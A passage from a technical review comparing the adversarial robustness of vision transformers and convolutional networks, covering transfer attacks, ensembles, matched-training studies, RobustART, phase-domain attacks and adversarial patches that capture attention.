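| ViT-L-16 (512) | 28.0% | – | 34.3% | 26.3% | 28.4% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 9.8% | 11.8% | – | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | 8.2% | 13.5% | 28.0% | – | 15.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 24.7% | 55.3% | 24.4% | – |

Perturbations made on BiT-M-R50x1 fooled ViT-L-16 on 11.8% of images, compared with 34.3% in the other direction. Transfer rates can be much higher within a family. Perturbations made on either ViT-B-16 or the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 fooled the other about 90% of the time, and the rates between the two ResNets were 87% to 89%.

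Mahmood and colleagues conclude that transfer is generally low between model families and high within them, but they note exceptions. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled BiT-M-R152x4, another CNN, about as often (24.4%) as they fooled ViT-L-16, a transformer (24.7%). On CIFAR-10, perturbations made on a BiT fooled a ResNet less than 10% of the time. Transfer between two CNNs can therefore be as low as transfer between a CNN and a ViT, so something other than attention, perhaps pretraining or size, must account for part of the low transfer.

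Transfer also depends on input size. Perturbations from the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 fooled the 224-pixel version of the same architecture only 43.4% of the time. An attacker has to resize the image for the second model, which probably damages the perturbation.

Transfer rates also depend on the attack. FGSM examples made on ViT-B-16 fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, compared with 43.4% for MIM and only 21.0% for PGD. PGD is the far stronger white-box attack, but its perturbations can fit one model so closely that they fail on another. For this reason, Mahmood and colleagues limited PGD and MIM to 10 steps in the transfer tests. A low transfer rate is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker without the weights could achieve.

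### An ensemble of a transformer and a CNN

If a perturbation rarely fools both a ViT and a BiT, a system that uses both might be safer than either alone. Mahmood and colleagues built one from ViT-L-16 and the largest BiT for each dataset that randomly picks one of the two models to classify each input. Its average clean accuracy was about 85% on ImageNet and 98% on CIFAR-10, so the defence reduced accuracy very little.

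Based on the transfer table, this ensemble looks moderately robust even to a white-box attacker. MIM examples generated on ViT-L-16 fool that model every time and BiT-M-R152x4 26.3% of the time. If each model is equally likely to be used, the attack would succeed on 63.15% of images, leaving 36.85% robust accuracy.

That calculation assumes that the attacker uses only one model's gradient. An attacker with both sets of weights can look for a perturbation that fools both, by following a weighted sum of the two gradients:

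xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign( w·g_ViT + (1 − w)·g_BiT )

Here α is the step size, w is the weight on the ViT, and each g is the gradient of that model's loss with respect to the image. Low transfer shows that a perturbation made for one model has little effect on the other. A single perturbation could still be made to fool both, since the attacker has hundreds of thousands of pixel values to adjust.

A linear approximation shows roughly how much weaker an attack becomes when it targets both models at once. Suppose the entries of the two models' gradients are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. A step along the sign of the gradients' sum then raises each model's loss by 1/√2, or 71%, of what a step aimed at that model alone would achieve. This 29% reduction matters little at a budget of 0.062, because far smaller perturbations already defeat each model on its own.

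Mahmood and colleagues' version, the self-attention gradient attack (SAGA), also multiplies the ViT's gradient by a map of where the model attends. It succeeded on 74.0% of attempts on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet. (The supplement's table implies 87.3% for ImageNet.)

The weights needed careful tuning. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the BiT still classified 0.1% of images correctly and the ViT 94.9%, because the BiT's larger gradient determined nearly every sign. Putting almost all the weight on the ViT's gradient lowered both models' accuracy to about 25%. Average robust accuracy was 47.5% under the untuned attack and 26.0% under the tuned one, and a better attack might lower it further.

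The ensemble held up much better when the attacker did not have the weights. In one test, RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, was allowed 10,000 queries per image. The ensemble raised robust accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Single models did badly whatever their architecture. On CIFAR-10, ViT-L-16 had 14.5% robust accuracy and ResNet-56 had 0.8%. On ImageNet, ViT-B-16 had 1.6%, less than ResNet-50's 3.1%.

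Part of the ensemble's gain probably comes from choosing a model at random rather than from mixing architectures. RayS searches for the boundary between classes and relies on the same image getting the same answer each time, which this ensemble doesn't guarantee. An attacker who knew this could repeat each query. Random choice is also weak against repeated submission. An image that always fools the ViT and never the BiT has a 50% chance of getting past one check, but a 94% chance of getting past at least one in four.

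The other black-box test was harder for the ensemble to withstand. The attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training images, labelled them by querying the ensemble, trained a substitute model on those labels, and then attacked the ensemble with MIM perturbations generated on the substitute. The ensemble still classified 57% of the attacked images correctly, 26.2 percentage points more than a single model.

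In preliminary attacks on single models, the results depended heavily on the choice of substitute. When the attacker had all the training data and used VGG-16, an older CNN, as the substitute, ResNet-56 kept 4.8% accuracy and ViT-B-16 kept 46.8%. When the attacker had a tenth of the data, ViT-L-16 kept 84.4% against a VGG-16 substitute, 92.4% against a ViT-B-32 without pretraining, and 53.0% against a ViT-B-32 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The transformer substitute was more effective than VGG-16 only when it was pretrained, and anyone can download a pretrained transformer.

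### Weak attacks or different features

Shao and colleagues described transfer from ViTs to CNNs as high. They used only FGSM, because earlier work had found that one-step perturbations transfer better, and tried budgets up to 0.1. Perturbations made on ViTs raised the error rates of CNNs sharply, and at large budgets sometimes raised them more than perturbations made on other CNNs did. Error rates stayed low when perturbations made on CNNs were applied to ViTs.

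This agrees with Mahmood and colleagues' results better than the two descriptions suggest. Their FGSM perturbations made on ViT-B-16 fooled ResNet-50 on 44.0% of images, while those made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B-16 on 22.2%. Shao and colleagues' error rates also include images the target model got wrong before any attack, which make up around 30% of images for their weaker CNNs. This makes those CNNs look easier to fool, but it can't explain why perturbations made on ViTs fooled the same target more often than those made on CNNs.

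They extend the frequency account to explain this, assuming that the fine patterns that work against a CNN are particular to that network, while an attack on a ViT has to use coarser features that other models share. They don't test this assumption. In Mahmood and colleagues' table, contrary to the general pattern, ResNet-50's perturbations fooled BiT-M-R50x1 more often (55.3%) than ViT-B-16's did (40.8%).

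Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, asked whether weak transfer from ViTs was due to the models' features or to the attack. They suspected the attack, because perturbations made on better and larger transformers did not transfer more often. Under MIM at 16/255, perturbations made on DeiT-T (5 million parameters) fooled ResNet-152 on 45.6% of images, compared with 44.7% for those made on DeiT-B (86 million parameters).

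An ordinary attack on a ViT uses only the class token from the last layer. But every layer produces a class token, and passing each one to the model's final classifier turns a 12-layer transformer into 12 classifiers. Naseer and colleagues attacked all 12 at once. They also trained a small module at each layer to align its token with the final classifier, because the first six classifiers were almost useless. They kept the transformer's own weights fixed, and the training took less than a day on one GPU.

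The fooling rates below are for perturbations made on DeiT-B, before and after these changes. DIM is MIM with the image randomly resized and padded at each step.

| Attack | ResNet-152, before | ResNet-152, after | BiT-ResNet-50, before | BiT-ResNet-50, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.6% | 49.1% | 18.7% | 37.9% |
| MIM | 44.7% | 70.2% | 37.0% | 61.6% |
| DIM | 59.1% | 84.9% | 56.2% | 80.1% |

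The same perturbations also transferred to object detection. DETR, a transformer that locates objects in images, scored 38.5 on a standard measure of detection quality with clean images, 22.9 after ordinary MIM on DeiT-B, and 16.9 after the improved version.

Much of the low transfer from transformers to CNNs was therefore due to a weak attack. Naseer and colleagues attribute all of it to the attack, but their method needs a transformer as the source, so it doesn't address transfer from CNNs to transformers. Perturbations made on the CNN VGG-19 fooled ViT-L on 12.8% of images under MIM and 16.9% under DIM. Those low rates could be due to a real difference between the models, or to attacks that nobody had yet improved.

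### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later attacks have raised transfer from CNNs too. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many of them under one protocol, with 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates for perturbations made on ResNet-50. I-FGSM is essentially PGD without a random start, VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient with the average gradient at nearby points, and GRA is a newer gradient-based attack.

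| Attack | VGG-16 (CNN) | Inception-v3 (CNN) | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MIM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

Better attacks raised the success rate against the ViT sixfold, but they also raised it against the CNNs, and the gap between the ViT and VGG-16 grew from 29 to 38 percentage points. An attacker who has only a ResNet-50 will still find a plain ViT harder to fool than another CNN. Swin, which computes attention within local windows, has much less of this advantage, and under I-FGSM it was barely harder to fool than Inception-v3.

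An attacker can use several source models at once instead of only a ResNet-50, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) compares attacks that do this. Simply combining the models gave an average success rate of 20.3% against nine ViTs and 27.6% against eight CNNs. CWA, another way of combining them, was more successful against the ViTs (30.5%) than the CNNs (21.3%). *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports that an attack designed to transfer between CNNs and transformers did so strongly in both directions at 16/255.

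A transformer is often the best single source model for transfer attacks. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), attacks made on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T had clearly higher average success against a varied set of architectures than attacks made on CNNs. Shao and colleagues had found much the same with FGSM. *TESSER* (2025), an attack that uses a ViT as its source, had an average success rate of 86.88% against other ViTs and 74.4% against CNNs, and it reached 53.55% even against adversarially trained CNNs.

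Adversarial training can also make a model a better source of transfer attacks. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made perturbations at 16/255 on four small models and tested them on eight larger ones. Targets with standard training averaged 32.9% accuracy when the sources also had standard training, and 26.6% when the sources were adversarially trained. Attacks from adversarially trained sources transferred better both from CNNs to ViTs and from ViTs to CNNs.

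Most of these tests use a perturbation budget of 16/255, and transfer at 4/255 should be lower for every pair of models. Even at the larger budget, the ViT's remaining black-box advantage depends on the attacker having the wrong kind of source model. It protects against an attacker who reuses perturbations made on a ResNet, but not against one who guesses that the target is a transformer and makes new perturbations on a downloaded transformer.

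A transformer may be a worse choice than a CNN against an attacker who crafts perturbations on another model of the same type. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured transfer among classifiers of medical images. Perturbations made on one ViT fooled the other ViTs 91.1% to 93.4% of the time, compared with 72% to 82.4% among CNNs.

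## Transformers and convolutional networks trained the same way

Tests on public models could not separate the effect of architecture from the effects of size and training. To isolate the effect of architecture, Bai and colleagues trained two networks of similar size and accuracy on ImageNet and attacked both.

### A gap of four points

Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, with ResNet-50, a CNN. They trained each for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. That is the usual length for a ResNet but a third of DeiT's default, so they also dropped three of DeiT's regularisation techniques, which might have hindered training in such a short run. DeiT-S reached 76.8% clean accuracy and ResNet-50 76.9%.

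They then ran AutoAttack on the ImageNet validation set. At a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%, a gap of 4.3 points. Among the public models that Shao and colleagues attacked at the same budget, ViT-S/16 had much larger leads of 34.9 points over ResNet50-32x4d and 32.2 over ConvNeXt-S. At 4/255, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 both scored 0.0%.

ViT-S/16 had about twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, and pretraining on 14 million images. Shao and colleagues also attacked public versions of DeiT-S, which had neither advantage. Between them, the two papers give AutoAttack scores for DeiT-S trained in three ways:

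| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Bai and colleagues, 100 epochs | 76.8% | 22.1% |
| DeiT-S | Public model | 77.7% | 30.2% |
| DeiT-S | Public model, distilled | 79.3% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Bai and colleagues, 100 epochs | 76.9% | 17.8% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Public model | 77.6% | 13.2% |

Distillation trains a model to imitate the outputs of another model, its teacher. The distilled DeiT-S has one extra token for this purpose and is otherwise the same network. Its score is 21 points above that of Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S, nearly five times the gap between their two architectures. The larger DeiT-B gained even more from distillation, going from 20.4% to 42.7%. The teacher in both cases was a CNN, so whatever the distilled models learned from it, they didn't learn its fragility. (Shao and colleagues used 1,000 test images, which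 leaves a margin of about three points either way on each of their scores. That is too little to explain these differences.)

The 4.3-point gap might have been different in a second training run with a different random start, since each score appears to come from a single trained network. Sampling error is negligible because the test used tens of thousands of images.

The training recipes also differed more than the abstract's phrase "unified training setup" suggests. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the traditional optimiser, and no regularisation except weight decay. They trained DeiT-S with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately, and three strong kinds of data augmentation: RandAugment, which distorts images at random; MixUp, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. The difference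 in augmentation could well matter, since changing ResNet-50's augmentation was enough to reverse the ranking in their test with textured patches.

They trained a ResNet-50 on the full DeiT recipe, with AdamW and all three augmentations, and it reached 76.3% clean accuracy. But they used it only in their tests of distribution shift and reported no AutoAttack score for it. That score would have most directly measured what architecture contributes to adversarial robustness without adversarial training.

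### The activation function

The models couldn't be ranked at 4/255 because both scored zero, so Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with adversarial training. To save computation, they generated the training perturbations with a single PGD step at 4/255.

The first attempt worked for ResNet-50 but failed for DeiT-S, which kept only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Bai and colleagues concluded that images both heavily augmented and adversarially perturbed were too hard to learn from early in training. They gradually strengthened the augmentation over the first ten epochs instead, and DeiT-S's accuracy under the attack rose to about 44%.

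DeiT-S now clearly beat ResNet-50, keeping 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 26.41%. Bai and colleagues then looked for the part of the transformer's design or training that made the difference. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the AdamW optimiser, and it became unstable and sometimes collapsed with the strong augmentations. Changing the activation function, the nonlinear function between layers, worked. ResNets normally use ReLU, and transformers use GELU.

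| Adversarially trained model | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

One substitution added 9.1 points under AutoAttack and left the two architectures 0.01 points apart.

The two functions look almost alike on a graph. ReLU returns its input z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU has no jump:

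GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), with slope Φ(z) + z · φ(z)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the normal density. If a unit's input is −0.1, its slope with ReLU is 0, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, even though increasing the input to +0.1 would activate the unit and raise its slope to 1. With GELU, the slope is 0.42 at −0.1 and 0.58 at +0.1, so the gradient at −0.1 is a reasonable estimate of the gradient at +0.1.

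Adversarial training uses gradients both to perturb images and to update the model's weights. If many units switch on or off as the trainer perturbs an image, the gradient no longer describes the loss at the perturbed image. The perturbation is then weaker than it could have been, and the model learns to resist weak attacks. Weight updates have the same problem. Bai and colleagues took the idea of using a smooth activation from earlier work on "smooth adversarial training" led by their coauthor Xie, who had argued with his colleagues that ReLU's lack of smoothness weakens adversarial training. A misleading gradient does the most harm when a method takes only one step per image, so the gain from GELU might be smaller with more steps.

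Gradient masking doesn't explain the gain. A smoother network should be easier to attack using gradients, and the improvement was slightly larger under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, than under PGD.

There's no sign that GELU helps without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-S uses GELU, but with standard training it was only slightly more robust than ResNet50-32x4d in Shao and colleagues' test. The GELU result therefore explains a gap between adversarially trained models, but the cause of the 4.3-point gap between models with standard training is still unknown.

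### The objection to a shared recipe

Shao and colleagues respond directly to Bai and colleagues. They prefer to compare public models, each tuned by its own designers, because using the same training recipe for all of them may be suboptimal for some architectures and so bias the comparison.

Bai and colleagues' own results support the first half of this. When they adversarially trained DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe, using SGD and no strong augmentation, its clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points to 59.9%, and its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%. They say a transformer overfits on ImageNet without strong augmentation. They also say the gradients in its attention layers differ greatly in size, so SGD, which applies one learning rate to all of them, moves some parameters too far and others hardly at all, whereas AdamW evens out the steps.

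However, the designers of public models tuned them mainly for clean accuracy, and the best recipe for clean accuracy may happen to help or hurt robustness. Distillation raised DeiT-S's clean accuracy by 1.6 points and its robust accuracy at 0.001 by 12.9 points, though nobody chose it for robustness. Comparing each architecture at its best would require recipes tuned for robustness on both sides, which public checkpoints don't offer.

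### RobustART

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) compared far more models than Bai and colleagues did and came to the opposite conclusion about architecture. Their benchmark, RobustART, covers 49 designs: 37 CNNs, ten transformers and two MLP-Mixers. They trained every model on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same batch size, the same shape of learning-rate schedule and the same light augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping. The main exception was the optimiser. The CNNs used SGD, while the transformers and Mixers used AdamW because SGD fails on them.

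The benchmark has nine attacks, including FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, C&W and a transfer attack, at three strengths each. The ℓ∞ budgets are 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255, and the ℓ2 budgets are 0.5, 2 and 8. An image counts towards a model's worst-case score only if the model still classifies it correctly after every attack at that strength. Tang and colleagues divide this count by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack, not by the total number of images.

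Four of the top five models in the worst-case ranking were transformers, and the fifth was a Mixer. Under AutoAttack, all five were transformers. The paper gives exact worst-case scores for only a few models:

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Smallest budgets | Middle budgets | Largest budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Aligned settings | 66.7% | 22.3% | 0.06% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Usual transformer recipe | 75.1% | 18.7% | 0.04% | 0.0% |
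| Mixer-B/16 | Aligned settings | 62.6% | 19.9% | 0.10% | 0.0% |

For comparison, two large CNNs, WideResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3, had worst-case scores of 9.6% and 4.1%, apparently at the smallest budgets.

The aligned training recipe suited the transformers badly. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 76.3% with less than a third of the parameters. Shao and colleagues warned about this problem, which also complicates the scoring. Dividing by the number of initially correct images favours a less accurate model, because the images it classifies correctly are mainly the easier ones, which are probably harder to attack. The ViT still leads when scored on all images. Its score falls from 22.3% of initially correct images to 14.8% of all images, but WideResNet-101 would score only 9.6% even if it had classified every clean image correctly.

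The transformers' advantage in RobustART exists only at the smallest budgets. At the middle budgets, ViT-B/16 kept 0.06% of the images it had classified correctly, or about 21 of the 50,000 test images. Half a grey level is about twice the 0.001 budget at which Bai and colleagues found their own transformer ahead. The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Both found a transformer ahead at a budget below one grey level, and neither found an ordinary transformer with useful robustness at larger ones. Bai and colleagues give most weight to the standard budget and to adversarially trained models, so they conclude that transformers are no more robust. Tang and colleagues rank the models at budgets small enough for their robustness to still differ.

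The size of the lead probably differs because Bai and colleagues matched clean accuracy and let augmentation vary, while Tang and colleagues did the reverse. Tang and colleagues also found that the two augmentation methods they tested, one of them MixUp, lowered worst-case robustness in most cases. If that applies to DeiT-S, Bai and colleagues put their transformer at a disadvantage, since only DeiT-S had strong augmentation. The effect may be small. Switching ViT-B/16 from light augmentation to the usual transformer recipe lowered its score from 22.3% to 18.7% among images it initially classified correctly, but only from 14.8% to 14.0% among all images.

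In RobustART, some rankings also reverse with the attack or its strength, which makes any simple ranking doubtful. ViTs beat ResNets under AutoAttack but lost to them under FGSM. DeiTs beat ResNeXts, a family of CNNs, under PGD at 0.5/255 but lost to them at 2/255. Swin Transformers, which use local attention, behaved more like CNNs than like ViTs. That fits Shao and colleagues' view that a built-in preference for neighbouring pixels reduces robustness. However, ViTAE-S, a transformer that also borrows features from CNNs, was the most robust of all 49 models under AutoAttack.

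Some ordinary training choices had effects as large as the gap Bai and colleagues reported between architectures. Averaging a network's weights during training raised the robustness of RegNetX-3200M, a CNN, from 19.6% to 24.2% under the momentum iterative method at 0.5/255. Among CNNs, changing the optimiser from SGD to AdamW lowered the robustness of ResNets in most tests but raised that of the small MobileNetV3 from 11.4% to 21.6% under PGD.

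Label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class, raised Mixer-B/16's accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 0.2% to 8.3%. But the Mixer trained with the aligned settings, which include label smoothing, classified only 0.10% of images correctly under all the attacks at the middle budgets, so most of that gain was resistance to one attack.

Larger models were more robust in most families. The small, efficient CNNs were an exception, and in the EfficientNet family robustness to ℓ∞ attacks fell as the models grew. Tang and colleagues suspect that input size is the cause, because larger EfficientNets take larger images. They sampled small networks from three bigger ones, changing only the input size, and found that robustness fell as the input grew. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, that the effect of an ℓ∞ attack grows with the number of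 inputs, is a plausible explanation. Under ℓ2 attacks, which limit the total change to the image, the larger EfficientNets were more robust.

### Perturbing phase instead of pixels

Kim and colleagues changed the attack instead of the training. They suspected that the usual gradient attacks mostly add fine detail, which would make them unfair to CNNs. The Fourier transform describes an image by two quantities for each wave pattern in it: the magnitude M, which is the wave's strength, and the phase φ, which fixes where its crests fall. Phase carries much of the information about where edges and outlines lie. Their attack can change either quantity, or the pixels directly:

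X′ = F⁻¹( (M ⊗ δ_mag) · e^(i(φ + δ_phase)) ) + δ_pixel

The attacker picks one of the three δ terms and adjusts it to minimise

λ · L2(X′, X) − CE(f(X′), y)

The first term penalises visible change, and the second rewards a high cross-entropy loss for the correct class y. A larger λ gives a weaker attack. Kim and colleagues plot success rates against the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) to compare the three kinds of attack fairly. PSNR measures in decibels how close the attacked image stays to the original, with higher values meaning a closer match. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, a change of 0.001 gives 60 dB, 1/255 gives 48 dB and 4/255 gives 36 dB.

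The tests covered two ResNets, two ViTs, a DeiT-S and a Swin-B. Pixel perturbations were the most effective against the ResNets, and phase perturbations against the ViTs and Swin-B. Where attack success rates were high, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets under pixel attacks, but less robust under phase and magnitude attacks. Above 45 to 50 dB, where the changes were about one grey level or less, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets under phase and magnitude attacks, and every transformer was more robust than the ResNets under pixel attacks.

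The comparison also depended on attack strength for familiar attacks. Under FGSM, DeiT-S was more robust than either ResNet above 40 dB and about as robust as both at 30 to 35 dB.

A pixel attack can produce any image that a phase attack can, by adding the difference between the original and attacked images. A perfect pixel attack would therefore do at least as well as a phase attack at the same PSNR. Since the phase attack did better against ViTs, the pixel attack must have missed perturbations that were available to it, which has implications for all the earlier tests. Kim and colleagues offer a reason for the misses. They moved an image in a straight line towards its attacked version and tracked the features inside ViT-B and Swin-B. The features changed direction sharply along the pixel attack's path but hardly at all along the phase attack's path. Sharp changes make a gradient taken at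 one point a poor guide to the next.

If ordinary attacks miss perturbations in this way, some of the transformers' measured robustness reflects the attacks' failure to find them. We can't yet say this about the transformers' lead at a budget of 0.001. Kim and colleagues' pixel attack was less thorough than AutoAttack, since it was a single optimisation that stopped after five steps without progress. A budget of 0.001 also corresponds to 60 dB or more, well above the range where transformers did worse than convolutional networks under phase attacks.

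Further tests support the claim that ViTs depend on phase. Kim and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of the mixtures to the phase image's class and 0.3% to the magnitude image's class, while ResNet-50 assigned 2.0% and 0.1%. ViT-B also still had 85.6% accuracy on clean images when the researchers cut every magnitude by 90%.

Training also complicates this picture, because it can change which perturbations an architecture is most vulnerable to. The models were public checkpoints, and the DeiT-S had learned from a CNN teacher. Like the ResNets, it was most vulnerable to pixel perturbations. A DeiT-S trained without the teacher was more vulnerable to phase perturbations, like the ViTs.

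### What "inherently" can mean

Bai and colleagues' adversarial-training experiments cover enough combinations to show how architecture and recipe depend on each other. The table gives robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255:

| Model | CNN recipe (SGD, no strong augmentation) | Transformer recipe (AdamW, strong augmentation) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.3% | Collapsed with AdamW, unstable with the augmentations |
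| ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.3% | Not reported |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 31.9% | 40.3% |

With the CNN recipe, the ResNet with GELU beats DeiT-S by 8.4 points. With the transformer recipe, DeiT-S trains well but the ordinary ResNet doesn't train reliably. The architecture's effect therefore depends on the recipe and can't be given as a single number.

In the strong sense, "inherently more robust" means that a transformer beats a CNN of similar size under any reasonable training recipe. The results in the first column rule this out for adversarially trained models. There is less evidence for models with standard training, but the 4.3-point lead is small compared with the 21 points by which DeiT-S varies depending on its training.

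A weaker reading compares each architecture under the recipe that makes it most robust. The tied results of 35.50% and 35.51% under AutoAttack come closest to this. But Bai and colleagues stopped changing the ResNet once it caught up, and they didn't search equally hard for improvements to DeiT-S. Nothing suggests that 35.5% is the limit for either network.

People who download a model may care only about how robust it is as usually designed and trained. Compared this way, a plain ViT tends to be more robust than a ResNet when an attack can change each pixel by less than one grey level. Some of these models are trained with distillation or sharpness-aware minimisation, whose benefits may not be specific to transformers.

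The answer also depends on whether an activation function counts as part of the architecture or the training recipe. Bai and colleagues count GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function stays in the network after training and affects every prediction. If GELU belongs to the architecture, their experiment shows that an architectural detail can add nine points of robust accuracy after adversarial training. However, any CNN can adopt GELU, and it is unrelated to attention.

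## Attacks confined to a few image patches

The budgets considered so far let an attacker change every pixel slightly. In a patch attack, the attacker completely replaces a small area and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, much as a sticker on an object would. A 16×16-pixel square covers about 0.5% of a 224×224 image. Many ViTs split the image into 196 squares of this size, one per token, so an attacker can replace the whole input of one token.

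Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested this attack on models with matched training. They trained ResNet50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, including its strong augmentation, and used no distillation. Clean accuracy was 78.8% for ResNet50 and 79.9% for DeiT-small. They also trained a smaller pair, ResNet18 and DeiT-tiny, in the same way.

The attack fills one grid cell with random noise, then takes 10,000 gradient steps to lower the probability of the correct class. Pixels in the cell can take any valid value. For comparison, Gu and colleagues also applied 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as blur and noise, at the highest severity to randomly chosen cells. The fooling rates below count only images that both models in a pair classified correctly beforehand.

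| Cells changed | DeiT-small | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 4 adversarial | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |
| 32 corrupted | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| 160 corrupted | 22.1% | 43.4% | 35.8% | 56.4% |
| All 196 corrupted | 38.9% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 61.3% |

DeiT-small was less robust than ResNet50 to adversarial attack but more robust to distribution shift. One adversarial patch fooled it twice as often as ResNet50, while natural corruption of 160 patches fooled it half as often. The training recipe was designed for the transformer, so it is unlikely to have favoured the ResNet.

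### How one token can capture attention

Gu and colleagues blame self-attention, in which a softmax turns query-key scores (the attention logits) into the weights of an average over all tokens. If all 196 logits are equal, each token gets 1/196 of the weight, or 0.5%. Now suppose that the attacker raises one token's logit by 5:

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 195) = 148.4 / 343.4 ≈ 43%

That token now supplies 43% of the average, and each of the others supplies about 0.3%. A CNN's filters are fixed, so an attacker can change the values a filter combines but not the weight each value receives.

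To do much damage, the attacker has to raise the logit for many queries at once. *Give Me Your Attention* offers an explanation of how this can happen. In trained transformers, the queries often form one tight cluster and the keys another, far away. Moving a single key towards the queries raises its logit with nearly all of them. The key can move a long way because training makes the matrices that produce queries and keys amplify some directions strongly. In the first layer of DeiT-B, the product of these matrices had a maximum amplification factor of 175, compared with 0.8 before training.

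The same paper tested attention capture on the object detector DETR, which passes features from a CNN to a transformer. The attack maximises other tokens' attention to the patch. With a ResNet-101 as the CNN, DETR scored 54.4 for detection quality on 100 clean images. An ordinary patch covering less than 0.5% of the image lowered the score to 32.1. A patch optimised only to attract attention in the transformer's first layer, without using the detector's output, lowered it to 5.6. These scores exclude detections that mostly overlap the patch, so the patches impaired detection elsewhere in the image. With a ResNet-50 as the CNN, however, the score was 38.1 with the attention-only patch, no better for the attack than the 37.7 with the ordinary one.

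For image classifiers, the evidence is less direct. Gu and colleagues used gradients to measure how sensitive the prediction was to each pixel. The adversarial cell covered 0.5% of the image and accounted for 1.98% of the total sensitivity in DeiT-small and 0.42% in ResNet50. The transformer's share is disproportionate to the cell's size, but it is far from the near-total capture of attention that their mathematical analysis assumes. Pixel gradients are only a rough proxy for attention, though, and their attention maps also show attention shifting towards the patch.

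Their tests of other architectures support the explanation better. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet50's. Swin, which uses local attention, was about as robust as the CNNs, though Shao and colleagues had found it less robust than a plain ViT to tiny whole-image perturbations. Limiting attention to nearby cells seems to make a model more robust to patch attacks but less robust to whole-image ones. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a proposed defence against adversarial patches, still attributes their effect on ViTs to attention capture.

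### Smoothing the attention weights

If the problem is that one token can dominate the softmax, an obvious remedy is to make the softmax less sensitive. Gu and colleagues divide every attention logit Z by a temperature T greater than 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ/T) / Σₘ exp(Zᵢₘ/T)

With a softmax temperature of T = 2, raising one of 196 equal logits by 5 gives that token e²·⁵ / (e²·⁵ + 195), or about 6% of the attention, instead of 43% at T = 1. Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made DeiT more robust to adversarial patches at different temperatures and rarely reduced its clean accuracy. It also helped LeViT, a hybrid with convolutional layers, but made little difference to Swin, where a single token influences fewer others even without smoothing.

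They take this improvement as confirmation that attention causes the weakness. The confirmation would be stronger if they had tested an attack designed for the smoothed model, but they describe none. An attacker who knows that T is 2 can aim to raise the logit by 10 instead of 5, which would restore the 43%. A patch can do this only if it can move the key far enough, and the large amplification factors in trained models suggest that it may be able to.

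Smoothing could also weaken the attack without making the model safer. The derivative of a token's attention weight a with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a)/T. At equal attention, this is only 0.0051 when T is 1, and doubling T halves it. An ordinary attack would then be even more likely to work through the values rather than through the attention weights.

*Give Me Your Attention* found that, in most of the cases it measured in ordinary models, the gradient through the attention weights was about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. The paper's attack avoids this small gradient by maximising the logits before the softmax. Running such an attack on the smoothed model would be a fairer test of the remedy. Until someone does, there is good reason to withhold judgement, because Tramèr and colleagues succeeded against all thirteen defences they studied.

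### Patch-Fool and the density of the perturbation

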